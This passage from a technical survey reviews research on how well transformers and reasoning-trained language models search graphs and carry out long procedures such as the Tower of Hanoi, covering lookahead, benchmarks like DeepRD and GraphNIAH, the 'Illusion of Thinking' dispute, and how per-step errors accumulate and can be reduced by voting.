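A model could instead write only the correct path, 1 3 5 8. This is shorter, but to write 3 rather than 2, the model must already have worked out that 8 can be reached from 3. The text so far doesn't state this, so the model has to do the search in the single forward pass that produces the first step. The last step, from 5 to 8, is trivial by comparison.

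Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure this difficulty by the lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to know which next step leads to the goal. Let P be the path to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths from the start that otherwise share no point with P. Then

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where the bars stand for the length of a path. In the example, the path to 8 and the wrong path to 7 both have three links, so the lookahead is 3. If the wrong path ended at 2, the lookahead would be 1, because the model could quickly rule out that branch as a dead end. A chain without branches has a lookahead of 1 however long it is.

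### Star graphs

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task that needs lookahead. It uses the same star-shaped graphs as Xu and colleagues' test of direct answers, but the model has to write the whole path from the center to the end of a given arm, not only the first point.

They trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 such graphs. The test graphs had the same shape but different labels. All the models reached perfect accuracy on the training data, but on new graphs with d arms they were right only about 1/d of the time, the same as picking an arm at random.

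The cause is teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier points of the path. After the first point of an arm, only one link leads onward, so the model can find each later point by looking it up in the list of links. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, only the first point still produces an error to learn from. Predicting that point takes a series of lookups from the goal back to the center, and, as with hidden parity, getting only some of them right does not reduce the error. If each of the l lookups has C candidate operations, training has to find one combination among Cˡ.

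Several tests support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a random first point, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one. The models learned the task when the training answers ran from the goal back to the center, because only one link leads into each point, so there is nothing to choose. Hiding the correct earlier points during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the later points of the path first. In most cases, though, models trained this way could not fit even the training data.

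The right trace for this task is the path in reverse. If the training data placed it before the answer, each step would be a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems on learning from written steps. Even when every step in a trace is correct, the wrong order can force the model to do the hard part of the computation in a single forward pass.

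Later work confirms that the architecture does not cause the failure. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund attributes the failure to excess supervision and shows that ordinary language-model architectures can solve the task when the training is changed. A transformer using the method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) solves close to 100% of the star graphs of every shape tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the insides of networks that learn to predict two tokens at once and finds that they reason backward from the goal. In an *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan concedes that such a striking failure requires arms that never branch, which isn't how natural language works.

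### Search inside one pass

Saparov and colleagues asked what a transformer can learn from training data that offer no shortcuts. Their networks received a graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and had to output only the next point on a path to the goal. They trained a tiny six-layer transformer on 883 million graphs of up to 41 points. Every position could attend to every other, unlike in ordinary language models.

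Whether the networks succeeded depended on their training graphs. Random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of 5. A network trained on a "balanced" mixture, with equal shares of every lookahead up to 20 and no useful heuristics, was nearly perfect on all types of test graph. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

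To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to find out what information each important weight depended on, and combined the results into a diagram of the computation for each of 2,000 graphs. Almost all the diagrams showed the same method. At each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. In the example above, point 1 at first stores 3, point 3 stores 5, and point 5 stores 8. The first merge adds 5 to point 1's set and 8 to point 3's set, so the next merge can add 8 to point 1's set.

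The reachable distance can double with every layer, as in the network that Merrill and Sabharwal constructed by hand. Here the networks learned such a method from examples alone, but they didn't always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than the training graphs required, so they didn't need to use each layer fully. This explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 soon reached its limit.

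Training also became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 sets of random starting weights for each graph size. The share of networks that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. On graphs of up to 31 points, there was no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. All their networks were small by the standards of language models.

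The researchers then let the networks write intermediate steps. One version used depth-first search, which follows a route until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last point with an unexplored link. Given the graph and the points visited so far, the network had to predict the next point. Three layers were enough for every graph size in the experiment, so longer searches no longer required more layers. But learning still became harder as the graphs got larger. On graphs of up to 35 points, larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

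A second format split each step into choosing a visited point that still had an unvisited neighbor, and then naming that neighbor. The results followed the same pattern. Even one search step requires the network to compare the list of links with the list of visited points, and both lists get longer in larger graphs. That may be why the trace removed the need for more layers without making large graphs easy to learn.

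### One long trace or many short ones

A model that takes a wrong turn can go back and continue in the same trace, or it can stop and try again in a new one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) compares these strategies on a graph with two separate parts of identical shape. The model gets a starting point and two possible targets, one in each part, and has to say which target can be reached from there. There is always a path that proves the right answer.

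They prove that one trace of polynomial length is enough for this task. But if TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many traces of constant length does little better than random guessing. Majority gates can count the votes in constant depth, so the short traces and the vote together are still a TC0 computation.

Mirtaheri and colleagues study traces of intermediate length with a simplified model in which each step of a trace queries one point and reveals its neighbors. If the graph consists of two paths of L links, L − 1 queries always find the answer, while (L − 2)/2 or fewer give exactly a 50% chance. They also construct bridge graphs, in which each junction in a row is connected to the next by a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links. With d such sections, the shortest path has l · d links. If the model only lets the search move outward from the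 start, somewhat more than 2 · l · d queries almost always succeed. With somewhat fewer than 1.5 · l · d, the advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, so a majority vote needs exponentially many attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that transformers obey these rules, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

The experiments used routes of three and five links, with a three-link dead end added at each junction. Four-layer transformers were trained on three kinds of traces, with the same total number of tokens for each kind. The table shows how often the trace contained valid evidence for one of the targets in graphs of depth 5.

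| Training traces | Valid evidence |
|---|---|
| the shortest path | 0.0% |
| a path found by depth-first search, without its detours | 11.16% |
| the whole depth-first search, with its detours | 100% |

The networks trained on shortest paths could not tell the routes apart in advance. A random walker who never revisits a point has three options at the first junction and four at each later one, where the other route from the previous junction also leads away. The chance of taking the short route every time is

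1 / (3 · 4^(d−1))

or 1 in 768 for d = 5. At that rate, one would need more than 500 independent attempts for an even chance that at least one is the shortest path. When Mirtaheri and colleagues sampled many traces per problem on smaller graphs, the success rates of the networks trained on short traces followed this kind of calculation. These networks also gained little from a larger token budget, because their training data did not show how to continue after a wrong turn.

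On a bridge graph of depth 2, three language models with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces) all needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they first described their general approach. Voting over many traces was of almost no use below that length, but additional attempts helped once the traces were long enough.

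Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that a network can learn to search from its own successes. They took a network trained on paths without detours, let it attempt new problems, and trained it on the traces that led to a valid answer. On graphs of depth 3, the share of traces with valid evidence rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. The traces also got longer, because the network had occasionally backtracked from a wrong turn and training reinforced this, although the original training data contained no examples of it. This fits the theory of outcome rewards in the section on training, since the network already succeeded often enough for training to reinforce its successes.

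### Deeper graphs

By 2025, reasoning-trained models appeared to have nearly solved path-finding. NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark, tests language models on questions about random graphs. On the hard part of its connectivity test, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 77% with a chain of thought and 83% with a vote over several chains. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and required the full path instead of only a yes or no. The reasoning-trained models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 79% and 75%.

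But these graphs need hardly any search. The average distance between two points in a random graph with N points and link probability p is about

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2

The graphs in the hard part of NLGraph have at least 26 nodes and an edge probability of at least 0.3, so the average distance between nodes is at most about 1.8. The lookahead cannot exceed the distance, so even the hard problems have an average lookahead below 2.

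Rameshkumar and colleagues created DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches from the start. Every problem has a path to the goal, and an answer counts only if the whole path is right. Every model's accuracy was high at small lookaheads and then dropped abruptly to zero. The reasoning-trained models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the others, but their accuracy also collapsed at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and earlier when the start had more branches. The team could afford to test the full version of o3 only on small samples at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more.

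Accuracy dropped even earlier when the team rewrote the links as sentences, such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked only for the next step of a proof. R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy then settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

To remove the search, the team also tested chains of 2 to 1,536 links without branches. The model only had to find the link that starts where the last one ended. All models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on long chains. But when the prompt listed the links in the order of the chain, all models were nearly perfect.

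R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limit, so a shortage of tokens does not explain the failures. They tended to write less as the lookahead increased, although a complete search would have required more tokens.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's traces for two samples of 20 failures each, all at lookaheads of at least 300. In one sample, R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, and in the other it gave a wrong path. A trace can contain several kinds of error, so the columns add up to more than 20.

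| Error in the trace | Answered "no path" | Gave a wrong path |
|---|---|---|
| missed a link at an intermediate point | 15 | 13 |
| missed a link at the start | 5 | 3 |
| invented a link | 2 | 16 |

After missing a link, R1 usually continued correctly but on the wrong branch. In one trace, it considered the link from 860 to 227 and then wrote that the list didn't contain it. Wrong paths often involved both a missed link and an invented one.

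### A missing algorithm or a missed link

These failures could mean that the models have no general search procedure, or that they have one but often misread the list of links. The results on chains support the second explanation, because sorting the links almost eliminated the errors. Sorting puts the next link right after the current one without changing the graph, the number of steps or the length of the answer. The iteration head and the automaton had the same difficulty on longer inputs.

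The errors in R1's traces also suggest that it follows a method. The traces mostly show an orderly search with a gap, whereas they should be disorganized if R1 had no method. At a lookahead of 300, even if lookup errors are rare, one is likely to occur somewhere along the path (the next section covers how such errors accumulate).

This evidence is not conclusive, though. A model can solve a sorted chain by copying the list, so this test does not show that it can search. Rameshkumar and colleagues do not report a similar test for graphs with branches. The falling token counts are also ambiguous. A missed link cuts off everything behind it and ends the search early, but a model that gives up would also write less. An occasional misreading does not have to make the search fail, either. A careful searcher who found no path would reread the list, since a single missed link can cause that result.

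The answer also depends on whether looking up a point's links counts as part of the algorithm. If it does, a model whose lookup becomes unreliable as the list grows may have learned breadth-first search and still lack a general procedure for finding paths.

How much this matters in practice depends on the graphs people ask about. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of points in large real networks. In a knowledge graph based on Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is in the 99th percentile, so most questions about such a graph are within the range the models could handle. In a collection of mathematical proofs, however, half have 16 or more lines. If we treat the number of lines as a rough equivalent of lookahead, many of these proofs are in the range where next-step accuracy was already falling sharply.

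### Longer texts and newer models

Results from 2026 confirm that reasoning-trained models now handle shallow graphs well. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of statements that two variables are equal and asked whether two others must be equal too, which is equivalent to testing reachability in a graph with two-way links. With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and GPT-5-mini had error rates of about 1% even at the hardest density of links, and a 2025 version of R1 had an error rate of about 3.4%.

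Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 4.4% of questions wrong when one statement was enough to answer them, 58% when two were needed, and about 85% when three were needed. The error rate can exceed 50% because all these pairs are equal, so a model that tends to answer "no" will mostly be wrong. R1's error rate also rose with distance, from 0.04% at three links to 0.78% at seven. Seven links is far less than the lookaheads at which models failed on DeepRD.

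*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GrAlgoBench, which has 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 points taken from real networks such as airline routes and Wikipedia links. Three of its nine tasks call for exploration: counting paths in a tree whose total weight exceeds a threshold, counting the points within k links of a given point, and finding the greatest distance between any two points. The models tested were mostly open ones, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 families, along with several trained on reasoning traces, such as QwQ-32B, Light-R1 and Skywork-OR1.

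Most models fell below 50% accuracy on graphs of more than 120 points. On the exploration tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's consensus answer over several attempts was right for 50% of the graphs with 31 to 50 points, 40% with 51 to 80, 18% with 81 to 120 and 10% with more than 120. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode scored 96% and 89% in the two smallest size ranges.

The team names errors in single steps, poor memory and redundant reasoning as the main causes. The models also used many tokens to check their own work, usually without finding mistakes. In another test, accuracy fell when the same graph was given a wordier description. The algorithm and the number of steps were unchanged, so this is further evidence that finding the links in the text is a large part of the difficulty.

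Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used much larger graphs in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, GraphGym, has 202 tasks on graphs of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points. A sparse graph of 10 points takes about 200 tokens to describe, and one of 10,000 points takes about 117,000. Most tasks combine two to four simpler ones, and scores were on average about 20 points lower on combinations of four than on single tasks.

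When Qwen2.5-72B had to work in text, the share of its answers that were exactly right fell from 31.7% on graphs with 10 points to 0.5% on graphs with 10,000. This is an older model without training for long reasoning, so the numbers do not apply to current models, and many of the tasks are harder than finding a path. GraphGym also lets models write a program, so that the computer, rather than the model, executes the algorithm. Wang and colleagues consider the classical graph tasks almost solved in that setting, since standard Python libraries already contain the algorithms.

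The most recent results come from *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 and 3.8 Flash, and three Qwen3.5 models, but no Claude or GPT-6 model. The graphs consist of real scientific papers from April 2026 or later, so the models can't have memorized them. The prompt describes each paper and its references, mixed with unrelated text, and the model has to decide whether a series of citations connects two papers. Each citation can be followed in either direction.

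Each graph has two separate parts generated by the same random process, so a part's structure does not reveal the answer. Within each part, other paths lead away from both ends of the correct path, so a model can't avoid the search by starting from the goal, as it could with a star graph.

On paths of 16 and 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov do not report this for the Gemini models. When asked how many papers can be reached from a given paper, four of the eight models never answered correctly, and the others got worse as the number of papers increased. Asking for more reasoning effort did not reliably help.

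Tran and Saparov conclude that the models often stop searching before they reach the answer, but unreliable lookup would produce the same pattern. Each part of the graph is a tree, so only one path connects any two papers in the same part, and a model that overlooks a single citation on that path will answer "no". It will also answer "no" when that is correct, which keeps its overall score near one half. Counting is even more sensitive to missed citations, because missing one anywhere makes the total wrong. These models are newer than the ones tested on DeepRD, yet they failed on much shorter paths. The most likely reason is that DeepRD lists its links as bare pairs of numbers, while here each citation appears within a long text.

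## Long executions and accumulated errors

In the graph searches of the previous section, one overlooked link was often enough to make the answer wrong. Every long procedure has this weakness, so a model can know the right algorithm, carry out nearly all of its steps correctly, and still fail almost every time. The length of procedure it can complete depends on its step accuracy, which is the share of individual steps it carries out correctly, regardless of whether the earlier steps were right.

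### From step accuracy to length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. It then completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. The length H that it completes with probability s follows from

p^H = s

H · ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), H is about 69 steps if p is 0.99, 693 steps if p is 0.999 and 6,931 steps if p is 0.9999. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can hide progress. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy, but it increases H about tenfold.

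The usual test case is the Tower of Hanoi. N disks of different sizes are stacked by size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. The table shows how often a model would complete the solution at three levels of step accuracy.

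| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

To have an even chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, a model must average no more than one error in about 1,500 moves. Adding a disk roughly squares the success rate, because the solution for N + 1 disks contains the solution for N disks twice, with one move in between. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, the success rate is 77% with eight disks, 60% with nine, 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 2% with twelve. On a plot against the number of disks, the success rate appears to collapse suddenly, even though the error rate per move is small and constant.

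The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If accuracy declines as the text gets longer, the model will fall short of the predicted length. If errors cluster in a few attempts, the other attempts will get further than predicted. A model that corrects its mistakes will also get further than predicted.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

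*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public dispute about failures of this kind. It tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides using a single free space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, even one longer than necessary.

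The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 (R1's counterpart without reasoning training), OpenAI's o3-mini, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces. Each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and they used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Checker Jumping became too hard for them with four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves, and River Crossing became too hard with three pairs, which takes 11.

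Shojaee and colleagues also found that the thinking models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, until about the point where accuracy collapsed. On larger puzzles their traces got shorter, although most were well below the token limit. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula accounts for much of the collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that accuracy it would solve only 3% with nine disks, so it is unsurprising that it solved almost none of 25 attempts. The collapse alone is therefore no evidence that R1 lacked an algorithm or abandoned it for larger puzzles.

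Other results do not fit a constant error rate. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 before its first error, but with twelve disks it failed before move 50. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the solution for ten disks. The model therefore failed on moves it had produced correctly in the smaller puzzle. If the error rate were constant, the earlier failure could only be due to chance. Shojaee and colleagues take such cases as a sign of inconsistency.

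Accumulated errors also can't explain a failure by move 4 in River Crossing. Few available moves in that puzzle are safe, so the model has to search for a solution, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the models had also seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. The researchers had expected an improvement, since following a method should take less work than finding one. But the models probably already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard programming exercise. If they failed because they made mistakes carrying it out, describing it would not help.

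The same experiment with Checker Jumping is harder to interpret because the pseudocode in the prompt describes a depth-first search through the possible moves. Such a search can take many more steps than the solution has moves, so the prompt did not reduce the task to writing down prescribed moves.

### Objections to the experiment

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that attributes the failures to the design of the tests. It is weak evidence. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and had to correct the comment's calculation of token limits. The comment reports no success rates for its only experiment, and Lawsen acknowledges that the budget did not allow enough trials. The objections vary in merit, but one is clearly right.

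In the comment, Lawsen first attributes the failures to output limits. A move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models failed at eight or nine disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 or 5,100 tokens. Lawsen had originally calculated a limit of around seven disks because he wrongly assumed that the models write out the whole list of moves again after every move.

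In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that the models stop early by choice, and cites one that cut its list of moves short to keep the answer from getting too long. This probably explains some failures, but a model that only stops early leaves a list that is correct as far as it goes. Shojaee and colleagues report wrong moves, the first typically coming around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten.

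Some critics also blamed random sampling. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, and a longer answer has more chances for an unlucky draw. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky draws are not the main cause. Errors can still accumulate without random sampling, because the most probable token may be wrong at, say, one move in a hundred.

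The objection about River Crossing is correct. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. These puzzles have no solution, so a model that recognized this still scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and pointed out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This takes almost 200 crossings but hardly any search, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are far shorter but very few sequences of moves are safe. The number of moves is therefore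 a poor measure of difficulty when a puzzle requires search.

Lawsen describes a similar problem with Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one. No fast method is known for finding the shortest solution in general, so models that followed the instructions may have attempted a much harder task than the one they were graded on.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. This shows that the models can state the algorithm, which counts against the idea that they failed because they did not know it. But it does not test whether they can execute the algorithm, because the computer that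 runs the program makes all the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and are not evidence of whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi and asked for only the next few moves, then sent a new request with the resulting position. In ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, the model still began to fail at around eight disks, which suggests that long answers were not the main problem.

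They also let two copies of the model take turns, with a shared record of the moves. This worked worse, and problems began at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a program that carried out each move, rejected illegal ones and returned the new position. The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the moves they had made there. The experiment used one run per setting, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

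In these setups, the model doesn't have to keep track of the disks, but it is harder for it to follow a fixed pattern. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. Each turn in between uses the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A model that writes the whole solution can continue this pattern, but one that is given only a position has to work out what comes next. After a legal but wrong move, the pattern may no longer lead to the goal, in which case the model has to plan a new route.

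The results rule out output length as the only cause of failure. The Tower of Hanoi requires both making a plan and following it, so the results do not show whether the wrong moves came from bad planning or from mistakes in following a plan.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model is given both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so it only has to execute. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. The plan is the one or more words the model gets in each turn, whose numbers it must look up and add to a running total. If "alarm" stands for 88, "coach" for −31, "doubt" for −64 and "cable" for −32, the total is 57 after a first turn of "alarm, coach" and −39 after a second turn of "doubt, cable".

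In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families got one word per turn and had to answer directly. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model would lack.

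In separate tests, the models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. When they got the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The errors came from combining these operations while keeping the total up to date.

The second experiment measured how many words a model could process in a single turn and give the right total at least 80% of the time. Without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four words, while R1 processed more than 100 with one. The table shows the results for four other reasoning-trained models, along with the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent.

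| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are errors that remained in the final total. The models may have made more mistakes in their traces and corrected them, so their accuracy on a first try could be lower. Sinha and colleagues tested the frontier models on only 20 to 50 examples each, so the rates are rough estimates.

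DeepSeek-V3's failure without a trace does not confirm the theoretical limit on a single forward pass. Sinha and colleagues note that adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a network could in principle do it in parallel. They therefore also had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices, which they expect to be inherently serial. Without a trace, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and with thinking they could multiply many more. But multiplying two matrices is only one step of the series, so although a trace clearly helps on both tasks, neither failure without one is evidence about serial depth.

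The results support Sinha and colleagues' interpretation of the Apple experiment. They argue that the models had the right plan, since the models followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake in executing it. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi well but River Crossing less well, because there the models had to find the plan themselves and failed within the first few moves.

### After a mistake

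In the experiment with one word per turn, step accuracy fell as the conversation got longer, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The drop could come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

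With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But all of these models did worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training on text prediction, because a text full of mistakes most likely continues with more mistakes.

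Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of a perfect run, because the model makes no errors to see in such a run. The early loss of perfect runs in the first experiment must have other causes, such as the growing length of the text. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where the model can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. It might also have contributed to the loops that Su and colleagues observed, since their models could see all their earlier moves.

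Thinking removed the effect. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right, and their traces did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that deleting the thinking from earlier turns may help by making each turn start afresh.

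Gemma 3 models did worse after errors even with a chain of thought, and supplying matching traces for the earlier turns did not prevent this. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, because the checks used up the available text length and introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped. This works for a running total, where the last value contains everything the next step needs, but not for tasks that depend on older information.

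The experiment put errors into earlier answers, not into the trace the model was writing, so it does not show that thinking models recover from mistakes within a trace. Shojaee and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve a puzzle, it tended to settle on an early wrong solution and stay with it for the rest of the trace.

### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. The models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model. Their order depended on the puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro had the highest overall success rate, at about 80%, and lasted longest on Checker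 Jumping as the difficulty increased.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model using a real algorithm would get worse gradually, and that the sudden drops they found are a sign of heuristics. Their own analysis contradicts this. If the model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi with n disks is p to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, which falls steeply as n grows even if the model applies the right algorithm with a constant error rate. They also count unfinished and unreadable answers as "collapse", so some of the failures may reveal little about step accuracy.

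All six models are older than the current frontier models. Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit sums (see the section on multiplication) allow a rough estimate of the error rate for newer ones. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 sums right, which corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 19,500 columns. Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 right, which corresponds to one in about 6,200. The true rates could differ by a large factor because each model was tested on only 20 sums. The estimates also assume independent errors, which is wrong here because some answers had hundreds of wrong digits.

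### A million steps

At one error in 19,500 steps, a model would practically never complete a million steps without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report that a system built from language models completed the 1,048,575 moves required to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error.

The system, called MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contains only the information needed for that step. The model outputs a move and the resulting position, and a program passes this position to the next request. No request includes the history of the run, so the requests do not get longer and do not contain the model's record of earlier mistakes.

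This alone would not be enough, because a single wrong move still ruins the run. The program therefore asks for each move several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all wrong answers to a step are the same. If each vote is independently right with probability p, the correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The table shows what this means for a model with a step accuracy of 99%.

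| Required lead k | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about four votes per move on average, because the model's answers rarely differ. With a lead of eight, even a model that is wrong one time in ten would have a 98% chance of a perfect run, using about ten votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues say this is why fairly small models without reasoning training are sufficient.

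Voting on long stretches of the solution would work much less well. In the worst case, the vote is reliable only if the model gets the whole stretch right more than half of the time. By the formula at the start of this section, a model with 99% step accuracy meets this condition only for stretches of up to 68 moves. It would almost never produce a correct complete solution to vote for.

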